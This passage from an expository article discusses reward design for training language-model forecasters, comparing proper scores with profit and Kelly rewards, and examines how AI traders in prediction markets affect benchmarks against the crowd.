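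All three rewards have the same best answer in theory, but the one that mainly counts errors near 0.5 barely improved calibration. The main comparison used a single training run per reward, so the small difference between the Brier and log versions may be due to chance.

More accurate models have not necessarily had an edge over the crowd. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.199 on Polymarket questions, worse than the market's 0.151. An average of seven trained models beat OpenAI's much larger o1 but not the market price. Afifi and colleagues later used similar training to teach a model with 35 billion parameters to do its own research. Its accuracy improved and its calibration error fell by 31%, while its searches dropped from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt.

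*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. Outcomes are also noisy, since an excellent forecast of 70% looks bad whenever the event doesn't happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore rewards forecasts for being close to the price in busy markets, and reports that models learn better this way than from outcomes. But a model that learned this perfectly would reproduce the market price and have no edge. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between the two rewards as a trade-off between variance and bias.

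Betting profit is a much more dangerous reward, because the Brier-sized bets that Gu and colleagues describe pay more for exaggerated forecasts. Expected profit before costs is linear in the forecast, so the most profitable forecast is always 0 or 1. If the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.52, a model trained on this profit should learn to answer 1. It might often pick the right side of the market, but its probabilities would be useless to anyone else.

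Bankroll growth under Kelly betting doesn't have this flaw. With a forecast of p and a price of b, a Kelly bet multiplies the bankroll by p/b if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the log version of edge, so rewarding it is the same as training on the log score. A developer who wants a trading system can therefore train the forecasts on a proper score and choose the bets separately.

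Conversely, a model can become more accurate but earn less. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small model to predict whether the next day's Bitcoin market would be rising, flat or falling. After training, it classified days more accurately but earned lower returns. They attribute the lower returns to a reward that ignored risk and the size of price movements.

### AI traders in the reference crowd

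As AI systems trade more, they become part of the crowd they are scored against. Suppose a system's forecasts are typically off by 8 percentage points and market prices are off by 10. The system's expected edge is 0.10² − 0.08² = +0.0036. If AI traders then reduce the typical price error to 7 points, the same system's edge falls to −0.0015. A constant edge over several years would mean the system had improved as fast as the market.

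The evidence that this is already happening is anecdotal. The start-up founder whose Kalshi winnings were reported in Astral Codex Ten also said that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the remaining easy money. The article predicts that if AI keeps improving, bots will mostly compete with each other for the money that sports fans lose. Such anecdotes can't show how much of the trading is done by AI systems, or how much those systems have improved prices.

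AI traders could also make prices worse if they share the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated markets in which language models traded with one another. The correlation between models was 0.68, or 0.40 between models from different families. By the formula for related questions given earlier, ten traders provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68, and about as much as 2.2 at 0.40. These correlations may be too high for real markets, because the simulation used a test designed to trigger common misconceptions. But if a few models came to dominate a market, a system built on a different model could gain an edge just by not sharing their errors, while a system built on one of the dominant models would tend to agree with the price.

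Some entrants may trade in the markets that the evaluation uses. A company that bets on its forecasts before the deadline pushes the price towards those forecasts and reduces its measured edge. Evaluators can ask entrants to disclose their trading and leave out markets where the entrants hold large positions.

To track progress over several years, an evaluator also needs a reference that doesn't improve with the market. The evaluator could run the same open model, with the same prompt and search tools, in every round, and report how far each new system is ahead of it. Changes in the crowd then don't affect the comparison. But as with the two-way difficulty adjustment, an ageing reference model will tend to make newer systems look better than they are.
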